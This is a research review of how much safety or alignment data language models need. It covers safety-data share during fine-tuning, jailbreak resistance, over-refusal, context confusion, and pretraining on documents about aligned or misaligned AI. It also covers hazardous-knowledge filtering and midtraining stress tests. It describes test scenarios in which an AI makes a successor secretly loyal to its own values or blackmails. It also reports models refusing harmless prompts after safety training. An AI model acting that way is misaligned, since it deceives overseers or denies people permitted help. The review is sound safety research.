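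In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) settled on making safety examples 10% of the fine-tuning data. Developers rarely publish the data from a model's original safety training, so the team had the model generate a substitute by writing safety-related requests and answering them. A second model flagged the unsafe answers, and the team replaced those with safe ones. They kept the total number of examples fixed, so safety examples replaced task examples. The average share of harmful answers across five tasks and four safety tests fell from 6.28% to 0.58% for Llama 3 8B, from 16.41% to 10.70% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 45.54% to 13.68% for Mistral 7B.

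A larger share of safety data often gave worse safety results. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.86% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, one of the safety tests, with 10% safety data and to 8.07% with 30%. The higher figure is still below the model's 10.50% before any fine-tuning. The paper's theory doesn't predict this increase. Its upper bound on the loss of safety contains a term proportional to 1/λ, where λ = r/(1−r) and r is the share of safety data. This term shrinks as r grows, since 1/λ falls from 9 at a share of 10% to about 2.3 at 30%.

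Fang and colleagues suggest that the rebound occurs because the extra data adds noise, but a shortage of corrected answers could also explain it. For Llama 3, nearly all the benefit came from these answers. With the model's uncorrected answers, the average was 5.91%, barely better than with no safety data. The team tried to make corrected answers half of the safety data, but unsafe answers typically made up less than 10% of what the model wrote. If the corrected answers ran out, a larger share of safety data would have diluted them with examples that taught the model little.

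The source of the safety data mattered more than its share. Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers. The columns come from different tasks and tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Safety data | GR-SAP experiments, 10% share | DataRx experiments, about 1% share |
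|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 20.24% |
| Aegis | 3.62% | 7.50% |
| BeaverTails | 31.60% | 59.23% |
| Each paper's own method | 0.58% | 4.31% (from Aegis), 13.70% (from BeaverTails) |

Mixing in 1% safety examples, only about 70 to 100, nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers when the examples were chosen at random from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm. Both teams blame low-quality examples in the dataset. When Zhang and colleagues kept only refusals of harmful requests, balanced as in Pham and colleagues' method, the rate was 27.89% instead of 59.23%, so much of the damage probably came from answers that weren't refusals. If the task data doesn't cover harmful requests, even a few bad answers to them have a large local share and can set the model's behaviour as easily as a few good ones.

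DataRx selects examples that teach the model something it doesn't already do. It first averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers. An answer's refusal score, R, is its similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second. Each candidate then gets the score

R(request, answer in the dataset) − R(request, model's own answer),

and the method keeps the candidates with the highest scores. These are requests that the model currently handles badly. In a simpler test, the team gave every safety example the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the requests differed. Requests that the model had previously answered unsafely gave better protection than requests it already refused, in all three models.

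Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data mixed into GSM8K. A small amount of Aegis data sharply lowered the attack success rate, but in some cases a larger amount raised it again, possibly because the model overfitted to the risks in a narrow set of examples. With BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share grew. Where safety improved, over-refusal usually rose.

### What general data does to refusals

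Those dose curves came from varying the amount of safety data. Two other studies tested dilution more directly by varying the general data mixed with it.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built the Egida dataset from harmful requests, many of them inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They fine-tuned models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In one experiment, they mixed Egida with general preference data, which made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the mix. Every mix containing general data left the model less safe than Egida alone, and safety fell further as the share of general data rose. The paper calls the general data "safe" and the harmful requests "unsafe", so its advice not to mix in safe data means leaving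 out ordinary conversation.

The mixture formula doesn't obviously predict this result, because ordinary conversation contains few jailbreaks. But the team tested the models on topics and attack styles missing from the training data, so the refusals had to generalise. Ordinary examples may teach a model to refuse only requests that closely resemble the harmful examples, much as clean data made some backdoors more precise. Many jailbreaks also disguise a request as a story or code, so they look like ordinary requests.

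The advice to leave out general data is based only on attack success, but such data is usually included to limit over-refusal. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in one test and 70% in a harder one after training on 50,000 safety examples. Qwen 2.5 72B showed no such rise even with 100,000, so the effect varies greatly between models.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) added refusals to the fine-tuning data of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. They increased the number of refusals to 1,539 but kept only 200 general examples, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50.0%. Either the larger number of refusals or the smaller general share could have caused this increase. The next version kept the same refusals and raised the general data to 1,700 examples, or 48.7% of the mix.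 Over-refusal fell to 23.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely also fell, from 100% to 87.5%.

They then varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% of the mix, keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful answers in every run. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The model handled every harmful request safely with up to 30% general data, then 93.8% of them at 40%, 87.5% at 50% and 93.8% at 60%.

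The fall in over-refusal is the credible part of this curve. Menezes and colleagues trained one model per setting and tested each on 34 harmless and 16 harmful requests. Over-refusal fell from 11 requests to 2, then rose to 4, and the safety figures never differed by more than two requests. The rise at 60% could easily be chance, as the team acknowledges. They recommend a general share of about 40% but haven't checked whether this holds for larger models.

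A more targeted kind of harmless data also reduces over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training on difficult jailbreaks, first alone and then with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the harmless prompts reduced refusals of such prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1% for the version trained on the hardest jailbreaks. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports balanced results with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal. Equal numbers worked in both cases, but the right ratio probably depends on how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

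### Safety data that misses the problem

Fine-tuning can also cause harm on requests that don't look harmful, when the model applies good advice in the wrong context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) trained four open models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was the right choice, such as a recommendation that a wildlife survey preserve its full sound recordings. It then tested the models on situations in which privacy matters, such as whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sounds. One model advised preserving the raw recordings, on the grounds that the noise could reveal when people were at home.

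The rate of misaligned answers on privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model. Training on choosing farm animals by sex had a larger effect on questions about gender equality, where the rate rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The models still did well on general alignment tests, so the harm was much narrower than in emergent misalignment.

The team tried the standard remedy of mixing in safety examples, using 500 to 4,000 from a general safety dataset and, separately, the 2,483 from Bianchi and colleagues. Neither dataset reliably reduced misaligned answers on privacy, even when 4,000 examples made up 80% of the mixture. Results were similar for gender equality and physical safety, with modest improvements in a few cases. But about 50 good answers to privacy questions, less than 5% of the mixture, brought the rate of misaligned answers on privacy back to its original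 level. Twenty-five good answers were enough for gender equality, and 10 to 50 were enough for physical safety, depending on the model.

The models' activations may explain why general safety data did so little. Before fine-tuning, the models represented the wildlife and privacy questions similarly, so training on one group moved both in the same direction. The activation patterns behind the misaligned answers were almost unrelated across the three subjects, so general safety data may have had no common tendency to suppress. When Bakman and colleagues made the representations of the two groups less similar during training, misaligned answers fell substantially in most settings.

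### Coverage and share

These results suggest that coverage matters more than share, at least for context confusion. A set of safety examples making up 80% of the data failed, while one making up 5% succeeded, and the smaller set was much more similar to the test questions. However, the match was ideal because the team drew the smaller set and the test questions from the same pool of generated questions. A developer who wrote 50 privacy examples without seeing the test would probably need more. The Manacá results weakly support the same conclusion. Two versions had about 48% general data, but the later one added 135 helpful examples, including repeated ones about people in crisis, and over-refusal fell from 8 of 34 requests to 4.

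For openly harmful requests, covering many topics seems to matter much less. In Pham and colleagues' table, the attack success rate was at most about seven points lower with balanced refusals than with random examples, whereas going from 50 random examples to 250 lowered it by 36 points. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained on one to six topics and one to twelve attack styles and found no significant benefit from variety, while more examples clearly helped. Openly harmful requests probably have enough in common for a refusal learned on one topic to carry over to another. That would also explain why mixing in safety examples worked so well on Lyu and colleagues' direct requests but less well on those disguised as mathematics.

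None of these studies kept the safety examples fixed while increasing the amount of task data, which is what happens when a company fine-tunes on a larger dataset. If the local-share account is right, refusals of direct requests should hardly change, while responses to requests disguised as the task should become steadily less safe. A single experiment could test both predictions by varying the amount of GSM8K data and using both direct and disguised requests.

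Developers also need to know which situations the safety examples should cover. Bakman and colleagues found similar harm after training models on 391 ordinary questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. The questions asked the model to choose between options such as types of vehicle. After training, the models were more willing to choose between groups of people when asked which job applicants to avoid. Someone reviewing those questions for safety would have had little reason to add safety examples about hiring.

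## Documents about well-behaved AI in one per cent of pretraining

Before fine-tuning, a model has already learned from general text what an AI system is and how one behaves. Much of what it has read about AI is fiction and commentary about machines that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such text will act like those machines when told that it is an AI, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment. If they are right, documents about well-behaved AI might have the opposite effect, provided the rest of the corpus doesn't cancel it out. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas by pretraining language models that differed mainly in their training text about AI.

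### Four models and two sets of questions

The models have 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test format. One model trained on the unfiltered corpus. For another, the team used a keyword filter to remove text about AI and replaced it with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus. Two more trained on the unfiltered corpus plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of each stage. One of these two trained on documents about AI systems that chose a misaligned action, and the other on documents about AI systems that chose an aligned one.

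The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published material on AI safety. Each question puts the model in a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI has to design its own successor and can either give it the goals in the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the team generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind. These research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts and stories explained why the AI chose one action and rejected the other. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

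The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. It also includes several models described below. The post-trained models had a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text about AI | Before post-training, matching documents | Before post-training, no matching documents | After post-training, matching documents | After post-training, no matching documents |
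|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
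| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| Filtered, aligned documents throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Before post-training, the aligned documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions that matched them and from 40% to 6% on the others. Filtering helped much less. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate only to 51% on the matching questions and left it at 40% on the others.

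Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't show much of a preference for misbehaviour. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position, which pulls the average towards 50% when the test uses both orders. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to tell the two options apart, but it can't all come from that, since misaligned documents added after midtraining pushed the rate to 73.5%.

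### What post-training changed

All the models then received the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then through preference training on pairs of answers. Afterwards, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time on the matching questions, 11 points less than before post-training. The model trained with aligned documents made them 9% of the time, the same as before.

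This is weaker evidence of durability than it looks, because the post-training data did little to counteract the documents. Its safety examples mostly concern dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test concerns deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the cases in which post-training made a model slightly worse. Bakman and colleagues similarly found that general safety examples failed to protect privacy. The rates also stayed roughly level through another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code, but data that conflicts with the documents would be a harder test.

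The table's 21% for the model with misaligned documents throughout is surprising, because it is well below the unfiltered model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Any explanation must also account for why models that got misaligned documents only in midtraining or afterwards ended at 42% to 43%, worse than the unfiltered model. The model with misaligned documents throughout had also become markedly less misaligned before post-training, during the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, although such documents still made up 1% of its data. The team has no explanation for this and trained only one model per condition, so the result may be peculiar to that run.

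### Documents added only at the end

A full pretraining run is expensive, so developers would prefer to add documents late. Tice and colleagues tried this in two ways, using the same 500 million tokens of synthetic documents. In one, they spread the documents through midtraining, the last 9% of the run, where they made up about 1% of the data. In the other, they trained on a billion more tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic documents and half repeated from midtraining.

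The experiment has no proper dose curve, but this pair of runs comes close to testing dilution, because the same documents made up 1% of the data in their training stage in one run and 50% in the other. With aligned documents, the higher share reduced misaligned choices from 6.0% to 0.9% before post-training and from 13.8% to 9.4% afterwards. With misaligned documents, the post-trained models differed by 0.3 points. In a version with filtered data, the post-trained rates were 12.6% and 12.4%. The fiftyfold change in share therefore made little difference to the finished models. The concentrated documents also came last, so recency could explain their small advantage.

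The number of documents also seems to have mattered little, at least above 500 million tokens. The model that got aligned documents throughout trained on eleven times as many as the model that got them after midtraining, but it did no better on the matching questions after post-training. Misalignment rates also settled early in midtraining, so a smaller set might have been enough. Nobody has tried shares of 0.1% or 0.01% with the timing fixed. If these documents have a threshold share, as invented biographies do, all of these runs were above it.

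Late documents did much worse in another experiment. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half benign. In each comment, an assistant with a written set of values reflects on the preceding text. The comments average 53 tokens, so they made up 0.55% of the training data. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and placed the same comments either throughout the run or only in its final stage.

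On moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted, the model that got comments throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model that got them late, which did no better than a model that got none. But the late comments worked at least as well as the early ones for resistance to jailbreaks.

How closely the documents match the test may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' documents describe nearly the same situations as the questions, so a late dose can supply the answers directly. Values that must carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas may need to appear alongside many kinds of text. The table weakly supports this. On the questions without matching documents, the rate after post-training was 7.1% for the model that saw documents throughout and 13.3% for the one that saw them only in midtraining. But it was 8.7% for the model that got its documents after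 midtraining, which fits less well. The early advantage that Minder and colleagues found also depended on post-training answers written in the same voice as the comments.

### Why one per cent was enough

The overall share of 1% understates how much the documents contributed to what the models learned about AI. The keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, or about 46.5 billion tokens. The 5 billion synthetic tokens in that stage came on top of these, so by this rough estimate they would make up just under 10% of all the text about AI.

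Even that is probably far too low, because the filter was deliberately broad. The team wanted it to catch every one of 230 labelled examples of text about misaligned AI or similar conflicts, and accepted many false alarms to achieve this. It flagged any document that mentioned a large language model, or that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". The flagged documents include a news report that mentions a land-mine detector and a podcast transcript that advertises a networking course. If one flagged token in twenty belongs to a passage about how an AI chooses between actions, the corpus has about 2.3 billion such tokens, and the synthetic documents make up 68% of the combined total. If it is one in a hundred, they make up about 91%. Each question about a particular choice, such as how to design a successor, had about two million tokens of synthetic text, and the web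 may contain very little text about that choice.

The mixture formula can also be used to estimate the local share from the result. If the relevant natural text leads to misaligned choices 44.7% of the time, as in the unfiltered model, and the aligned documents never do, a misalignment rate of 9.2% implies that the aligned documents' local share is about 79%. The competing natural text would then be 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 3% of what the filter flagged, which is plausible.

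The same calculation fails for the misaligned documents. They were just as numerous, so a local share of 79% should have pushed the misalignment rate to about 89%. The observed rate was 51%, and even the most concentrated late dose reached only 73.5%. Text that isn't about AI may account for part of the gap. Much of the corpus is ordinary writing in which people disapprove of lying, cheating and sabotage, which favours the aligned option whoever is making the choice. The filtered model had seen almost no text about AI, yet it chose the aligned action 69% of the time. If so, general moral text would reinforce documents about good AI and dilute documents about bad AI. This doesn't explain why ten times as many misaligned documents, spread over the whole run, had less effect than a late dose.

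A high share of text about good AI isn't enough either. Tice and colleagues replaced the targeted documents with 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction, rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI companion. The stories made up between 1% and 2% of midtraining but worked much less well than the targeted documents. Much of their text is plot and scenery, and their AI characters seldom face the kind of choice in the test. Either difference could explain the weaker result, since the team didn't test them separately.

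### How close the documents are to the test

The most serious objection is that the aligned model had trained on something close to the answers. The instructions for each synthetic document contained the test question and both options, although they told the writing model not to copy the options word for word. There were about 2,800 such documents per question. The large fall on the textbook questions, from 40% to 6%, is evidence against this objection. However, those questions are similar to the others. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, and both are about oversight, deception and self-preservation.

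A capable model can also easily tell which answers the test counts as aligned. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model might likewise learn which answer an AI is supposed to give without becoming more likely to act on it. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice still made all four of the main models broadly misaligned, and the aligned documents gave no consistent protection.

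The best evidence on a larger model is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on 340 million tokens of the misaligned ones. They trained a third copy on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

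On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than between the original models, and all three chose the aligned action more often. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on all but two tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a test of willingness to blackmail, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

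In conversation, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents make alignment failures more salient, so that reinforcement learning can instil good behaviour from fewer examples. This might also help explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained with misaligned documents did so well after post-training. If OpenAI is right, part of the benefit comes from the documents' subject and would appear whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

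Dilution can't be the reason for the weaker effect, since OpenAI mixed nothing else into that stage. The later reinforcement learning may have overridden the documents, or their lesson may not generalize beyond situations like those they describe. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may be too few. Scale alone is unlikely to be the reason, because the early comments in Minder and colleagues' experiments helped more at the larger of two scales. On the untargeted dilemmas, their advantage over late comments grew from about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters and five times as much data.

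### Removing text instead of adding it

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and that doing both worked only slightly better than adding good examples alone. With aligned documents present throughout, filtering the rest of the corpus lowered the post-trained rate from 9.3% to 7.3%. Filtering may improve behaviour less because it removes bad examples without supplying good ones.

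In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that removing harmful text could even do harm. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. After safety fine-tuning, all the models had near-zero attack success rates. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that had weakened refusals in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, and measured the rates again.

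| Pretraining data | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

Inserting a special marker into harmful passages during pretraining, which lets the developer steer generation away from them, lowered the rate to about 8%. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left it at about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise from filtering is small, and keeping only the safest text also removed other information, so the gains from added data are better supported. Those gains came from an intervention much larger than 1% of pretraining. The rewritten text alone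 is more than 100 billion tokens, about 18 times as much as Tice and colleagues added.

Removal makes more sense when the aim is to keep a model ignorant, for example of how to make a biological weapon. It is still a partial intervention, because no filter catches everything. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the project that also produced Tice and colleagues' unfiltered baseline, first checks each document against a list of terms. About 92% of pretraining documents pass this check and are kept without further review, so a dangerous passage in unusual wording would stay in. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier for hazardous biology finds 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

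If a filter misses 2% of the documents about a pathogen, those documents matter more than their small share suggests, because no other text contradicts them, just as none contradicted the backdoor triggers. How much the model learns from them should therefore depend mainly on how many there are.

Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a small percentage of the Spanish stories, the model's loss on Spanish text fell quickly, meaning it was learning the language. They propose a method that tolerates such misses. It sets aside a small part of the network, lets the labelled Spanish text change only that part, and deletes that part after training. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the same part, even though the method doesn't restrict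 it to that part. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a more realistic subject, medical knowledge, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding only the medical tokens within them. With document filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. With token filtering, it did only as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Medical passages in documents about other subjects probably explain much of the gap, since a document filter leaves them in place. A stricter document filter can remove more of them, but it also discards more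 text on related subjects such as biology.

It is unclear whether the text that filters miss becomes more dangerous as models grow. Shilov and colleagues expect it to, because Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents to implant a backdoor at every model size, while a filter with a fixed error rate misses more documents in a larger corpus. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where both kinds of filtering became more effective, relative to no filtering, as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their evidence is more direct. The backdoor and medicine results are compatible if the amount of information to be learned matters, since scattered passages cover only some of the many facts that make up medicine.

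Anyone who obtains a filtered model's parameters can also fine-tune it on the missing text. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia with biology filtered out. Restoring the knowledge took 85 million tokens of biology text when the filter had removed only biology articles, and 92 million when it had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The stricter filter therefore added little protection. Active suppression seems to add more. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining with updates that deliberately raised the model's loss on medicine. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone.

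## Value documents followed by further training

Developers who train a model on documents about good conduct usually train it on a lot of other data afterwards. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents largely survived post-training, but little of that training concerned the situations in the documents. Two other studies from 2026 tested more severely whether such effects survive further training. In one, ordinary instruction data removed most of the effect, and in the other, a small number of contrary examples overturned it.

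### Compassion for animals after ordinary instructions

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals as the value to teach because standard safety training rarely touches it, which makes changes easier to interpret. They generated about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports and policy papers. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something competent institutions practise, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. They also claimed that an AI trained to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant comes to care about other species by itself.

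The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, research and city planning. A language model marks each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question doesn't. The researchers then trained both copies further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

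| Later instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage over questions and answers disappeared in two steps. The first 2,500 examples lowered the document-trained model's score by 29 points. Over the next 2,500, its score rose slightly, but the other model's rose by ten points, which closed the gap. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this odd ten-point improvement comes from structural differences between the two sets of chat data. The result therefore shows that the documents lost their lead, but not that they stopped having an effect. In a separate comparison, a model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on the same test, and one trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate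 towards people, and that effect was still significant after instruction training.

The initial lead is also hard to interpret. The first model trained on all 5.12 million tokens of long documents, while the second trained only on the 0.19 million tokens of short answers. Because the first model trained on 27 times as many tokens, the comparison can't show that documents work better than conversations. It also covers only one small model.

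Part of the 77% may have been overfitting. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model trained on one subject alone carries traces of it in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. For instance, when the researchers amplified those traces in a model trained on false facts about baking, its output shifted towards recipes. A model overfitted in this way might bring up animal welfare in almost any answer, which would raise its score on this test, and a little ordinary training might be enough to stop it. When the researchers mixed general web text into the same training run, the traces shrank sharply, even with one general sample for every ten documents. Two of the three models still learned most of the false facts, but the third learned them less well.

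Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch, because documents have a less durable effect on a model that has already had instruction training. However, they also saw a large drop after instruction training when they started from the base version of Llama, so the order of training can't be the whole explanation. The amount of data may matter more, since Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens of documents, about a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh. Ji and colleagues also showed that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, which would weaken the effect of any small amount of data added at the end.

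The kind of later training also mattered. In the base-model experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions reduced compassion a lot, but reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers did not reduce it.

### A shipping clerk with two possible motives

The second study used far more data and a task in which the later training could push the model in a chosen direction. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Each message lists the voyages and every crew's skills, record and price, and the clerk must name a crew for each voyage.

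One possible motive is to obey a charter that never mentions money. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if its skill at least matches the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, with three further rules for breaking ties. The other possible motive is profit, which favours the crew with the lowest total price because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

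Many assignments don't reveal which motive the clerk has. In one training example, a five-day voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors. A crew called Kest has skill 5 and no other crew has more than 3, so the charter requires Kest. Kest also charges the least, 405 coins against 510 for the next cheapest, so a clerk interested only in profit would make the same choice.

Training had three stages:

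1. Midtraining used synthetic documents about clerks who follow the charter or, for another copy of the model, about clerks who maximise profit. The team mixed these with an equal amount of general text. A control model trained on general text alone.
2. About 100 million tokens of general instruction data then turned each model into an assistant.
3. Finally, the team fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments, which taught it to do the job.

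The test used voyages for which following the charter and maximising profit would mean choosing different crews. On average, the crew chosen under the charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, and 190 million tokens of documents (four passes through about 47.5 million distinct tokens). When every assignment in the last stage was ambiguous, like Kest's, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control. The model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, compared with 55% for the control.

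The documents therefore kept their influence through 100 million tokens of unrelated instruction data, far more data than the few thousand examples that had been enough to lower the compassion scores. The last stage may have helped because it returned to the documents' subject without contradicting them.

### What 164 contrary examples changed

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the motives conflicted and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. The model trained on charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time. When the 164 examples favoured the charter instead, the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

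The table shows how often each model followed the charter.

| Model and midtraining | All assignments ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, charter, 190M tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, charter, 1B tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, general text only | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, profit, 190M tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B, charter, 190M tokens | 75% | 5% | 91% |
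| Gemma 3 27B, general text only | 43% | 10% | 85% |

Using five times as many tokens of charter documents barely changed the result after further training on contrary examples. In Gemma 3 27B, the documents had no detectable effect after that training. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of a few points mean little.

The effect of the profit documents lasted better. The paper describes the preference as reversing in both directions, but the profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38%. The control chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time after the same fine-tuning, so much of the documents' effect remained. The profit motive may have been easier for the model to keep because comparing prices is a single rule, while the charter is a procedure with many steps. The profit-trained model also gave unreadable answers in 9%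 of cases, so it may have been less stable.

The paper gives three figures for the number of tokens in the 164 examples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000. Each example was 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so one pass through them contains between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, and 45,000 is slightly too low. The other two figures could both be right if 80,000 roughly counts one pass and 180,000 counts both passes of the fine-tuning. The model learned only from the clerk's replies, which make up about 2% of each example, so the text that taught it to prefer profit may have been fewer than 4,000 tokens per pass. Whichever figure is correct, the midtraining documents contained more than a thousand times as many tokens as the examples.

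### Why the smaller set wins

The contrary examples were less diluted than their overall share of 2% makes them look. The other 98% of the assignments fitted both motives, so they provided no evidence against profit. All 164 fine-tuning examples that could distinguish the motives favoured profit, so their local share was 100%, like that of the documents that contain a backdoor trigger.

One way to understand the result is to treat the midtraining documents as setting the odds before fine-tuning begins. Suppose they set the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of following the charter. Suppose a clerk devoted to profit picks the cheapest crew 95% of the time, and a clerk devoted to the charter does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each contrary example multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 95/5, or 19. After one example the odds are 19 to 9 for profit, and after two they are 361 to 9. The ambiguous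 assignments leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. On this account, 164 examples are far more than enough to reverse the starting odds, and adding more documents can't help much because it changes only those starting odds.

Another experiment counts against this account. The team made 80% of the assignments ambiguous, 10% favourable to the charter and 10% favourable to profit. This mix removed most of the benefit of midtraining, although under this account equal evidence on both sides should have left the starting odds unchanged. The model seems to have learned how to act mainly from the fine-tuning examples, and to have relied on the documents only where those examples were ambiguous.

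That would make sense if a model treats the two kinds of data as evidence about different things. The documents are memos, reports and articles about how clerks behave, while the fine-tuning examples show the assistant answering a request in nearly the same form as the test. If each of the roughly 47,600 charter documents had carried as much weight as one fine-tuning example, they should have easily outweighed the 164 examples.

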